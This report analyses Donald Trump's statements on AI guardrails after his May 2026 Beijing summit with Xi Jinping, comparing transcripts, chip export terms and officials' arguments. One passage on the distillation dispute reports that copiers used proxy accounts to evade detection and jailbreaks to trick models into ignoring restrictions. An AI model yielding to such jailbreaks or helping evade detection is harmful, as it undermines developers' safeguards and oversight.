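# Trump's statements on AI guardrails after the May 2026 summit with Xi

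## The Beijing summit and the state of US–China AI relations

On May 15, 2026, flying home from a summit in Beijing, US President Donald Trump told reporters that he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on artificial intelligence (AI). On May 21, in the Oval Office, he said that he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi. He added that the United States and China were the two countries fighting for AI and that the others were "way behind".

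AI guardrails are limits or precautions meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. They range from a filter that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a weapon to a promise between two governments to keep AI away from the decision to launch a nuclear missile. Trump used the word without saying which guardrails he meant. The quotations come from the Senate Democrats' transcripts of the flight (*TRANSCRIPT*, 2026) and the Oval Office event.

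Both remarks stemmed from Trump's state visit to China from May 13 to May 15, the first by a US president since his own in 2017. He had planned to go in early April but postponed the trip because of the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel had begun in late February. He landed on the evening of Wednesday, May 13, and held the main talks with Xi the next day at the Great Hall of the People. On Friday the two had lunch at Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's top officials live and work, before Trump left for the airport.

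Trade, Taiwan and Iran took up most of the visit. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026), published the day Trump landed, lists three concrete American aims: a steady supply of rare earths (metals used in phones and weapons), a board to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and Chinese promises to buy American products. The results in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) closely match that list, with purchases led by 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods. The two leaders also agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and called for the Strait of Hormuz to reopen. Xi opened the talks by warning that missteps over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, could push the two countries into conflict, according to AFP's *Trump says made 'fantastic trade deals' with Xi, but details scarce*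 (2026). Neither leader mentioned AI in his opening remarks, which appear in full in the Senate Democrats' transcript of the meeting. On the flight home, Trump took a handful of questions on AI in a long session that kept returning to Iran and Taiwan.

After a summit, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the two may differ. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an NPR report, compares the American and Chinese accounts on eight subjects, from beef to tariffs, but not on AI. On Boeing, both sides confirmed the 200 aircraft, but only the Chinese added that Washington would guarantee a supply of engines and parts. Xi put Taiwan at the center of the relationship, and Trump told reporters that the two had talked about it a lot, yet the American readout did not mention it, as Michigan Public's *Key takeaways from Trump's China trip* (2026) noted.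 So if a White House readout omits a subject, that is only weak evidence that the leaders never discussed it.

### Why AI was on the agenda

On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws that let an attacker crash a program or take it over. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the core of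 Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to a group of large companies and about 40 other organizations so they could fix their software first. It warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

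The announcement unsettled an administration that had shown little interest in AI safety rules. Trump had revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. By early May, White House officials were discussing a plan to have the Pentagon test the safety of models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). One of Axios's sources said the plan predated the release of Mythos, so the model probably made an existing idea more urgent. Economic officials worried about slowing companies down, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack using AI.

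Washington would take the matter to Beijing because a dangerous model can do damage anywhere, whoever built it. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of Mythos soon. Hunnicutt and Bose (2026), in *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade and AI*, reported that US officials were also increasingly worried about advanced Chinese models and wanted "a channel of communication" to avoid conflicts arising from their use. The officials had not settled what form the channel would take.

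The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the US and China were considering regular meetings on AI, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The meetings would cover AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors, such as hackers and terrorists, using open-source tools. The last topic is especially relevant to China because many of its leading models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Once a developer has released such a model, it cannot recall it if someone uses it to commit a crime.

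### The quarrel over copied models

Washington also had a complaint about distillation. On April 23, three weeks before the summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo on the practice, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Companies legitimately use the method on their own models, but using it on a rival's lets a developer acquire some of the rival's abilities without paying for the research behind them.

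In the memo, Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of doing this on an industrial scale, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described how the copiers used proxy accounts to avoid detection, and accessed proprietary information with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Axios called the copiers "China-backed", which goes further than the phrase AP quoted, because a company can be based in China without acting on Beijing's orders.

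American companies had publicly named Chinese developers before the government did. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in February. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's coverage of the memo. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that on April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of firms responsible for such copying and authorize sanctions against them. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the US campaign as a new round of technology controls and attributed it to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

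The copying dispute and the alarm over Mythos were connected. If distillation works as well as the American companies fear, a Chinese developer will sooner have a model with comparable hacking skills, which makes talks more urgent. That prospect also makes American officials warier of sharing technical information with their Chinese counterparts. Kratsios traveled to Beijing with Trump's delegation.

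### Export limits on chips and the H200

Developers train and run frontier models on large numbers of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia makes the most sought-after ones. US export rules, which Washington justifies on national security grounds, bar Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. The argument in May 2026 was about the H200, a less advanced chip for which the administration had replaced a blanket ban with case-by-case review.

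Reuters reported on May 14 that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200 and that Nvidia had not delivered a single one. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* sets out the terms:

- Each buyer could purchase up to 75,000 chips, or roughly 750,000 across all ten.
- Nvidia's H200 sales to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States.
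- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the US had to verify each shipment.
- Buyers had to certify that they would not put the chips to military use.
- The deal included a 25% share of the revenue, routed through US territory.

By then China was holding up the sales. Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, and Trump told reporters on the flight home that China wanted to develop its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined the trip at the last minute, but the summit ended with no announcement about the H200.

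It is unclear whether Trump and Xi discussed chips. Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) quoted Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying that they "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting". On the plane, Trump said that the H200 chip "didn't come up" and then, in the same answer, that it did. Greer's and Trump's accounts may be compatible, because Bloomberg published Greer's comment early on Friday morning, Beijing time, before the lunch at Zhongnanhai, so he could not have been denying that chips came up there.

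Americans disagreed about the policy. Huang argued that selling China an older generation of chips keeps revenue and jobs in the United States. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the sales a threat to the American lead. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argued that more Nvidia chips for China mean fewer for American firms.

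### Earlier official contacts

Chip controls had already troubled the one previous attempt at formal AI talks. At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. No second round followed. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) treats this as an important public consensus on military AI. According to the same paper, both sides named AI as a promising area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea,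 on October 30, 2025, their first meeting of Trump's second term.

Different officials would lead the channel under discussion in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations, and China had involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister. The Fudan scholars saw this as practical because the two countries' trade negotiators already met often and had a stable working relationship. They also expected it to pull the AI talks toward trade questions, including export controls, on which the two delegations had been at cross-purposes in Geneva.

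### Timeline, May 4 to May 21, 2026

- May 4: Trump tells small-business owners that the United States is "leading China in AI" and that he will say so to Xi, according to the Senate Democrats' transcript. The New York Times reports that the White House may start vetting AI models before their release, a story relayed in AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026).
- May 6: The Wall Street Journal reports that Washington and Beijing are weighing official AI talks, with Bessent leading for the United States. Reuters passes the report on but cannot immediately verify it.
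- May 10: US officials previewing the trip say they want to explore a channel of communication on AI.
- May 13: Trump arrives in Beijing.
- May 14: Trump and Xi hold their main talks. Bessent tells the television network CNBC that the two countries will set up a protocol on AI safety, as Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports.
- May 15: Trump and Xi meet again at Zhongnanhai. On the flight home Trump makes his remark about guardrails.
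- May 17: The White House publishes its fact sheet on the summit, with no mention of AI.
- May 19: A Chinese spokesman says that the two leaders agreed to launch a "government-to-government dialogue on AI", in China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026).
- May 21: Trump calls off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony, as reported in AP's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). At an Oval Office event on refrigerant rules, he tells reporters that he discussed AI safeguards with Xi.

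## What Trump said on May 15 and May 21

Between May 15 and May 21, Trump took questions about limits on AI three times: from Bret Baier of Fox News in a Beijing hotel, from reporters on the flight home, and from reporters in the Oval Office. Each time he confirmed that he and Xi had discussed the subject and said that the United States was ahead. He never named a particular guardrail. His view of whether the two countries would cooperate changed during the week, mostly within a single day.

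The most complete transcripts of all three come from CQ Factbase, a transcription service, and are posted online by the Senate Democrats. The transcripts keep most of Trump's false starts, which is useful because he often abandoned sentences halfway when talking about AI, but they sometimes attribute words to the wrong speaker. CQ Factbase's version of one clause in the May 21 answer also differs from a newspaper reporter's. Whether Trump was speaking for himself or passing on what Xi had told him depends on which version is right.

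### The Fox interviews in Beijing

Trump gave Fox News two interviews at the Four Seasons Hotel in Beijing. Sean Hannity recorded one on May 14, after Trump's visit to the Temple of Heaven and before the state banquet. Neither man mentions AI in the Senate Democrats' *Sean Hannity Interviews President Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026). When Hannity asked what Xi wanted and whether the two leaders had made progress, Trump talked about Boeing jets, soybeans, American oil sales, Visa's exclusion from the Chinese market, and Iran.

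Two passages come close to the subject. In the first, Trump described calling about 30 American business leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, into the Great Hall in Beijing, unscheduled, to introduce themselves to Xi. Later, Hannity raised the theft of intellectual property. Trump said he had spoken to Xi "very strongly about that" and would like to see it "taken care of", though he also said that Americans did the same things to China. He did not mention the copying of AI models.

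On Friday morning, Baier asked Trump directly whether there had been any agreement on guardrails so that AI doesn't "go crazy, take over the world". Trump replied, "Well, we talked about it", according to the Senate Democrats' *Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026). He then called AI "mostly a great thing" and said the United States was leading China "by a lot". He credited his decision to let AI companies build their own power plants, saying the grid could never have supplied them.

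Trump said that other nations were also in the AI race, but that "it's mostly the two of us", meaning the United States and China. He began to say what would follow for "whoever wins the AI race" but broke off to predict that the United States would win, then added "if we are smart". He said Xi was "very surprised at how well we have done with AI" because China had taken a "gigantic lead" at the start and had since lost it.

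Trump had not answered the question, so Baier asked again whether there would be some buy-in for guardrails. Trump said "there could be" but expressed doubts, saying that the United States and China were competing and that it was hard for competitors to announce they would put guardrails on. "It really doesn't work that way too much," he said. He then talked about the cures that AI might bring to medicine and finished with "but we want to have some guardrails".

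That answer is the most informative of the three because it is the only one where he gave a reason an agreement with China might be difficult. He seems to have meant that a country trying to win has little desire to restrain itself. He wanted guardrails but doubted that rivals would adopt them, and he did not reconcile the two views.

It is unclear when Trump and Xi talked about AI. Trump told Baier that they had discussed the American lead "last night", which would mean Thursday evening, after the Hannity interview. That would explain why AI is missing from that interview, though a simpler explanation is that Hannity never asked about it. But Trump also told Baier that Xi had joked "last night" about the Strait of Hormuz, and he had already repeated that joke to Hannity before the banquet. Unless Xi told the joke twice, Trump was using "last night" loosely, and the phrase doesn't reliably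 date the AI conversation.

### On the plane, May 15

The government's official collection of presidential remarks includes the session as *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (Office of the Federal Register, 2026). The entry places the session in the press cabin at 3 p.m. and lists AI and semiconductor manufacturing among its subjects. By then Trump had answered questions on Iran, Taiwan, Cuba, tariffs, nuclear arms and political prisoners.

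A reporter who requested two questions on technology first asked whether advanced chips, like the H200, had come up at all. Trump initially said "It didn't come up", according to the Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). He praised Huang and said that Nvidia had much better chips but that China needed this one. Then he said, "And so yeah, it came up." A few sentences later he repeated that it had, and added that "something could happen on that".

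Perhaps he meant that Xi had not asked for the chip and that it had come up only in passing, but he did not say so. The middle of the answer is also unclear: "But we haven't budged -- no, because they chose not to." "We haven't budged" sounds like an American refusal to sell, but Washington had already approved H200 sales, so he may have meant Nvidia's better chips. "They chose not to" fits the H200 better, since Beijing was holding up those sales. Trump seems to have begun one explanation and switched to another. In the same answer, he first denied that the chip had come up, then said twice that it had.

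The reporter then asked what Trump wanted to get done on AI. In CQ Factbase's version, the reporter also began to ask whether he had brought up "Windows and", but Trump cut in with "We did", so it is uncertain what he was confirming. "Windows" may be a mishearing or a reference to the software flaws that Mythos had found. Trump then said of the AI race that "we're leading by a lot, but they're second and they're very strong", and added that the two leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

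Trump went on, "And he's very --", but the reporter interrupted to ask what kind of guardrails, and nobody asked Trump to finish the sentence. He was presumably talking about Xi. He may have been about to repeat what he had told Baier that morning, that Xi was "very surprised" by American progress, or to describe how Xi felt about guardrails.

Asked what kind of guardrails, Trump answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." Washington and Beijing had no such standard set. The closest thing was what Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima about nuclear weapons, which Trump did not mention. It is also unclear whether "we" meant Trump and Xi, Trump and his advisers, or Americans in general. If he meant his own officials, the phrase might include the plan to test models before governments used them. If he meant Xi, it would imply that the two had talked about AI at greater length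 than he described anywhere else.

He then said that AI was "fantastic" and listed what it could do for health, medicine, "operations, everything, the military". He counted the military among the benefits, although autonomous weapons were reportedly one of the dangers proposed for the talks. He mentioned dangers only in general terms, saying that AI has "also got some drawbacks".

Trump sounded more certain about working together as he spoke. He began with "possibly working together". After the remark about drawbacks, he said "And we're talking about --", stopped, and said "we probably will". His next sentence was "We're going to work together." About seventy words, including the reporter's question, separate "possibly" from "going to". In between, he gave no reason for the greater confidence, such as an offer from Xi or a date for officials to meet.

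Trump also stopped saying what the cooperation was for. At first, he said the two countries might work together "for guardrails". By the end, in his firmest statement about cooperation, he said only that they were going to work together, then added that he and Xi had had a very good conversation "about a lot of stuff". He probably still meant guardrails, as a listener would naturally assume.

Trump's remarks on the plane contrast even more sharply with the Baier interview. That morning he had said that guardrails between competitors didn't really "work that way", but by the afternoon he was saying the competitors would work together. His confidence grew within a single answer on the plane, which suggests that he was talking himself into it. He had seen Xi again between the two remarks, and a promise over lunch at Zhongnanhai would also explain the change, but he never mentioned one. Americans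 probably heard the remarks in reverse order, because Fox broadcast the Baier interview at 6 p.m. Eastern on Friday, when news outlets were already reporting what he had said on the plane.

Those reports mostly used his cautious wording. QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026) quoted the sentence containing "possibly" and observed that he offered few specifics. The Next Web also quoted "possibly", and put "Nothing was signed" in its headline. "Possibly working together" was safer to quote because it describes a conversation that had already happened. When Trump said "We're going to work together", he was predicting what two governments would do, as the head of one of them.

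#### "Could be, yeah"

The reporter tried once more to get a list, asking, "So biological, nuclear, cyber?" Trump said, "Could be, yeah. Could be." These are common categories of the worst things people might do with AI, such as designing a pathogen, getting help with a nuclear weapon, or breaking into computer systems. In talks between governments, "nuclear" can also mean keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The reporter did not say which meaning was intended, and Trump did not ask.

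The reporter supplied the list, and Trump agreed only that it might be right. He did not say that he had raised any of the three with Xi as an AI risk. At other points in the same session, he said that he and Xi had discussed nuclear weapons and hacking, but he did not connect either to AI. He said they had talked about "denuclearization", by which he meant reducing nuclear arsenals, including Russia's. When a reporter asked whether he had raised Chinese cyberattacks on the United States, he said that he had, that Xi had replied by bringing up American attacks on China, and that each country does such things to the other.

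The reporter then asked whether Trump and Xi had specifically discussed those risks. The CQ Factbase transcript mistakenly prints the question and what looks like Trump's answer as one speech by the reporter. The middle of it reads, "We discussed, I would say, almost everything you could discuss", with an exception for a reduction of tariffs. A question about Iran follows.

The words in the middle are almost certainly Trump's. A reporter had no reason to say "we" about a private meeting, and Trump had already told the same group that tariffs had not come up. CQ Factbase made the same kind of mistake in its transcript of the May 21 event, where a reporter asks what will happen if Congress withholds money for White House security and then appears to answer that the White House won't be very secure. Rev's *EPA Annoucement on Refrigerant Regulations*, a separate time-coded transcript, attributes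 that answer to Trump. Readers can check the official text for the flight, filed as DCPD-202600343, to see where the reporter stopped and Trump began.

If the line is Trump's, he was asked about three specific risks and replied that he and Xi had covered almost everything, which is weaker than a yes. In the unlikely case that the line is the reporter's, Trump did not answer. Either way, the transcript does not support a claim that the two leaders discussed AI and biological weapons, or AI and cyberattacks.

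Trump's other answers on the flight give some idea of how to take "We're going to work together". When he had something definite, he gave numbers, such as 200 aircraft and between 400 and 450 engines. When reporters pressed him on nuclear arms, he fell back on "I don't want to say anybody committed" and spoke of a good understanding. On Taiwan, he said he had made no commitment either way. No reporter asked whether Xi had committed to anything on AI, so Trump never had to say whether they had a definite commitment, an understanding or neither. His remarks about guardrails on the plane total a little over a hundred words, after which reporters went back to asking about Iran.

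### In the Oval Office, May 21

Six days later in the Oval Office, Trump announced looser rules on refrigerants, with supermarket executives around him. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Commercial Refrigeration Regulations and an Exchange With Reporters* (2026) gives the time as 11:47 a.m. Reporters asked about grocery prices, the White House ballroom, Iran, Cuba and the Supreme Court before one asked about AI. By Rev's timestamps, the AI passage runs from 32:02 to 33:11, a little over a minute. Nearly half of it was about the executive order that Trump had just postponed.

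The reporter asked about the order first. The order would have set up "a voluntary framework" for companies to share new models with the government before release, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). In the Senate Democrats' *President Trump Announces New EPA Rules on Refrigerants* (2026), Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He started to say what it would get in the way of, but broke off to say, "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". He added that AI was doing "tremendous good" and bringing in jobs, and that the order "could have been a blocker".

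The same reporter asked Trump whether he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi the week before. Trump did not catch the question. In Rev's transcript, he says "Who what?" and the reporter repeats it. CQ Factbase leaves out "Who what?" and prints the question twice in a row, so the reporter seems to repeat it unprompted.

Trump began, "Yes. I did. I discussed it and he acknowledges how well we're doing." He then said "We're doing well", followed by a clause about "the two of us" whose wording differs between transcripts. He said the two countries "are fighting for it" and others were "way behind; way, way behind". Those countries were fighting for it too, he said, and "everybody wants it but they're way behind". Without a pause he returned to the executive order: "But I didn't want to do it. I postponed that meeting." He corrected "meeting" to a press conference and then to a signing, and repeated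 that he hadn't liked what he was seeing. The whole reply took about 23 seconds, and the next reporter asked about the design for a triumphal arch.

Trump named no safeguard, and he used neither that word, which was the reporter's, nor "guardrails". He addressed the question only up to "I discussed it", then talked about who is winning. The only thing he reported about Xi's side of the conversation was that Xi recognized American success, which is close to what he had told Baier about Xi's surprise. Neither this answer nor the broken sentence on the plane shows how Xi responded to the idea of safeguards.

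The meaning of "it" changes several times in those 23 seconds. In "I discussed it", it means safeguards. In "fighting for it", it must mean AI, or leadership in AI, because nobody was describing a fight over safeguards. In "I didn't want to do it", it means the executive order, as the next sentence shows. A quotation that ended at "I didn't want to do it" would wrongly suggest that Trump said he had turned down an AI agreement with Xi.

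In the Oval Office, he also didn't mention cooperation, which on the plane he had described first as possible and then as certain. Asked about the same conversation, he described a fight between two countries. The omission is not a retraction, since the reporter had asked only whether the subject came up. But if he had an agreement, this was an easy opportunity to mention it, and China's Foreign Ministry had announced a government-to-government dialogue on AI just two days before.

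### Did Trump credit Xi with the two-country view?

The transcripts of the May 21 exchange mostly match, but they differ in a handful of words just after "We're doing well". The sentence about leading China and everybody else is the same in CQ Factbase, Rev and AP's report, apart from punctuation.

| Version | Wording | Whose view it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Democrats, from CQ Factbase | "He's doing -- it's the two of us" | Trump's, after a false start about Xi |
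| Rev | "It was the the two of us" | Trump's, though he does not say |
| The Epoch Times | "He said it was the two of us" | Xi's, as Trump reported it |

The Epoch Times wording appears in both NTD (2026) and Burg (2026), which are the same article, *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*, by the Epoch Times reporter Jacob Burg. They therefore count as one transcription of the tape. This is the only version in which Trump clearly attributes to Xi the idea that the race has two serious competitors.

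If Trump was speaking for himself, he was repeating a view he had already given Baier in nearly the same words. If he was quoting Xi, then Xi had privately agreed, in a conversation about safeguards, that no third country was close. That would be new information about how Xi sees the race.

Some details favor the false start. "We're doing well. He's doing --" reads naturally as Trump starting to say that Xi was doing well too. Trump had also used the phrase "the two of us" himself six days earlier, in the Baier interview. And a false start would make the missing words in Rev's transcript easier to explain, because Rev tends to remove false starts. Where CQ Factbase has Trump say "It was a press conference -- it was a signing, actually", Rev prints only the part about the signing. A transcriber who removes stumbles would drop "He's doing" but would have reason to keep "He said", because dropping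 it would change the meaning.

The tense suggests the opposite. Rev and Burg both transcribed "was", while CQ Factbase transcribed "it's". "It was the two of us" would be an odd thing for Trump to say on his own account about a race still going on, and the sentence that follows is in the present tense. The past tense would be normal after "he said". None of the transcribers is reliable enough for its reputation to settle the question. A few minutes later, Rev has Trump asking the head of Kroger whether the company has "sewers" in Washington, where CQ Factbase has "stores".

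The Office of the Federal Register's index for the event lists both AI and the president of China, but doesn't show who held which opinion. The official text is filed as DCPD-202600358, and the disputed words come a few seconds after Rev's 32:48 timestamp. Careful listening to the recording might settle whether Trump said "He's doing" or "He said". Until then, the claim that the United States and China are the only serious competitors can safely be attributed to Trump, while attributing it to Xi depends on what one reporter heard.

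Even a clear "He said" would prove only that Trump attributed the view to Xi, and Trump was not always firm about what Xi had said. On the flight home, a reporter asked him about a remark on American decline that he had credited to Xi, and told him, "We didn't hear him say that." Trump answered that it "might not have been from him", then a moment later said that Xi had said it that same day and "very publicly".

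## The administration's case that America can talk because it leads

Trump never explained why China would accept guardrails while it was trying to catch up with the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations for AI talks, gave a reason in an interview with CNBC's Joe Kernen. They recorded it in Beijing on the afternoon of May 14, the day before the flight home, and CNBC broadcast it a few hours later. Bessent made a much fuller case for the talks than Trump did that week.

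### Bessent's argument

When Kernen asked about Anthropic and Mythos in a CNBC interview, Bessent said he expected the next models from OpenAI and Google to make a similar jump in ability. He said the good news was that the United States was "the undisputed leader in the world here", according to CNBC's transcript (2026). The Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had "a very advanced A.I. industry", so "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

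He later said the two countries could have "fulsome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted the two countries would be having "the same discussions if they [the Chinese] were this far ahead of us". He said the United States would put its own best practices and "U.S. values" into the arrangement and "roll those out to the world". CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) has "wholesome" instead of "fulsome", but he probably meant that the discussions were full.

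Bessent skipped some steps, which a sympathetic reader could fill in as follows. American companies build the most capable models, so American officials find out first what such models can do, as they did with Mythos. China has reason to listen, because a criminal gang with a similar model could attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York. Washington can negotiate without fearing that an agreement will lock it into second place. If the world is going to adopt one country's practices, Americans would prefer that it adopt theirs.

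The focus on non-state actors also helps explain why a treasury secretary made the case. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, a Reuters story on the interview, Lawder (2026) reported that officials worried criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. Bessent told Kernen that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks on their weaknesses and would pass what it learned to smaller ones. He did not call for new domestic rules. He said that everything the AI companies had done with the government so far was voluntary, and that he wanted "the most innovation and the highest level of safety".

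Lawder reported Bessent as saying that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of the American lead. In the transcript, Bessent says only that the lead is why "we are able" to have the discussions. He may have meant that China agreed to talk because it was behind, or equally that the United States felt safe talking because it was ahead, which would not explain China's interest.

### What Trump repeated and what he left out

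On the plane the next day, Trump followed the same order as Bessent, beginning with the American lead, then granting that China was strong, and only then mentioning cooperation. In the Oval Office on May 21, he again went straight from safeguards to how well the United States was doing.

Trump said the two countries were racing each other and would also work together, but he didn't explain why they would cooperate. He never mentioned non-state actors or a protocol, and he named no risk, though Bessent had named one on television the day before. The risk Bessent described gives rivals a reason to cooperate, since both would suffer if a terrorist group got hold of a powerful model.

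Trump also never said that the talks were possible *because* America was ahead. In the Baier interview he had treated the race as an obstacle, doubting that competitors would announce guardrails on themselves. This doesn't quite contradict Bessent, who was talking about keeping models away from other people. But anyone who heard only Trump wouldn't have known that the administration had an answer to his doubt.

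Bessent's interview gives a small clue about when Trump and Xi discussed AI. He said "We're actually going to be discussing" guardrails, but the leaders' main meeting had already ended at about noon that day. His use of the future tense fits Trump's statement to Baier that they had talked about AI on Thursday evening, unless Bessent meant later talks between officials.

### "Leading China by a lot"

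Trump was claiming that the United States led in AI long before anyone asked him about guardrails. The PolitiFact fact-check *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) cites three examples from January alone. On January 13, he told CBS that the United States was ahead "by a tremendous amount". He said "by a lot" at Mar-a-Lago on January 16 and again on January 21 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he claimed to be leading both China and the world. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because experts said the lead was a matter of months.

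On May 4, Trump told small-business owners at the White House about his plans to see Xi in Beijing. "I look forward to that but I'll say, I'm leading", he said, and the audience laughed, according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at a Small Business Summit* (2026). He called the competition "very friendly". Reuters treated the joke as a plan, reporting in *Trump calls Xi meeting important trip, says US leads in AI* (Renshaw, 2026) that Trump would remind Xi of the American lead in AI.

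Trump rated third countries more highly that day than he did later. He said the competition was primarily China but that other countries were "very much active in it also". By May 21 he was describing them as "way, way behind".

Trump was already saying that America led in AI before reporters asked him about guardrails, so he did not invent the claim to justify AI talks. When they asked, he fitted the talks into it. An American who had followed his speeches since January would have heard the guardrails remark as another statement that America was winning.

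### Xi as a witness

Before the summit, Trump said he would tell Xi that America was ahead. Afterward, he told reporters that Xi "acknowledges how well we're doing". Agreement from a rival would make Trump's claim more convincing, but Xi was also the summit's host and had reasons to be polite. Trump's was the only account of the acknowledgment given to reporters that week.

Trump made a similar claim about the wider American recovery, which was easier to check. On May 15 he wrote on Truth Social that Xi had "very elegantly referred to the United States as perhaps being a declining nation". He said that Xi meant the Biden years and was "100% correct" about them, Bernama (2026) reported. In the same post, he said that Xi had congratulated him on his achievements, according to Financial News (2026).

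On the plane, Trump wavered over whether the remark about decline was Xi's. He then attributed other remarks to Xi, including that Trump's record was "virtually a miracle" and that the United States was the "hottest country anywhere in the world". The second phrase is Trump's own, and he used it at the May 21 event without mentioning Xi.

This suggests that when Trump reports Xi's praise, the wording is partly Trump's, and that he may turn a mixed or doubtful remark into a favorable one. Xi may still have complimented Trump on AI. Trump's statement that Xi "acknowledges how well we're doing" is reasonable evidence that AI came up in a friendly way, but it is poor evidence of what Xi thinks about the race and no evidence of whether he wanted guardrails.

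### Jobs and the midterms

Trump made his May 21 remarks at an event about the cost of living, less than six months before the November midterm elections. He said looser refrigerant rules would save Americans more than $2 billion a year. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Delays EPA Refrigerant Limits in Affordability Push* (2026) described the move as an attempt to address voters' worries about prices before the vote. Reporters at the event also asked about the midterms.

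Trump presented AI as good news for the economy, saying that it was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and that more Americans were working than ever before. He had made the same argument on May 4, after boasting of $18 trillion in new investment and the lowest jobless claims since 1969. He said that when people told him AI would take jobs, he replied that it might, "maybe a little bit", but would create many more. He then cited record employment and called it "the end of that argument."

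A record number of people at work does not show that AI created any of the jobs, because total employment tends to rise with the population. Most Americans did not share his optimism, either. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults, which YouGov conducted during the summit, most younger and older Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Trump plainly presented the American lead as an achievement of his presidency, but his words do not establish that he stressed it to win votes. He had said the same thing to foreign executives and politicians at Davos, ten months before the election. On May 15 and May 21 he was answering reporters' questions about AI and had not raised the subject himself. He may have been thinking of the midterms or of Xi, or simply repeating a phrase he likes.

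### What Americans thought

Two surveys conducted soon after the summit suggest how Americans might have received such a message. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) covers 1,068 adult citizens interviewed from May 18 to 22, and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed from June 22 to 28.

| Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
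| YouGov | Should the US and China draw closer or move further apart? | 35% closer, 15% further apart, 22% no change, 29% not sure |
| YouGov | Should US companies share AI research with Chinese companies? | Should 10%, should not 53%, not sure 36% |
| YouGov | Should they share medical research? | Should 39%, should not 31%, not sure 30% |
| Pew Research Center | Which country is more advanced in developing AI? | China 36%, US 12%, about equal 18%, not sure 33% |
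| Pew Research Center | How important is it that the US lead the world in developing AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |

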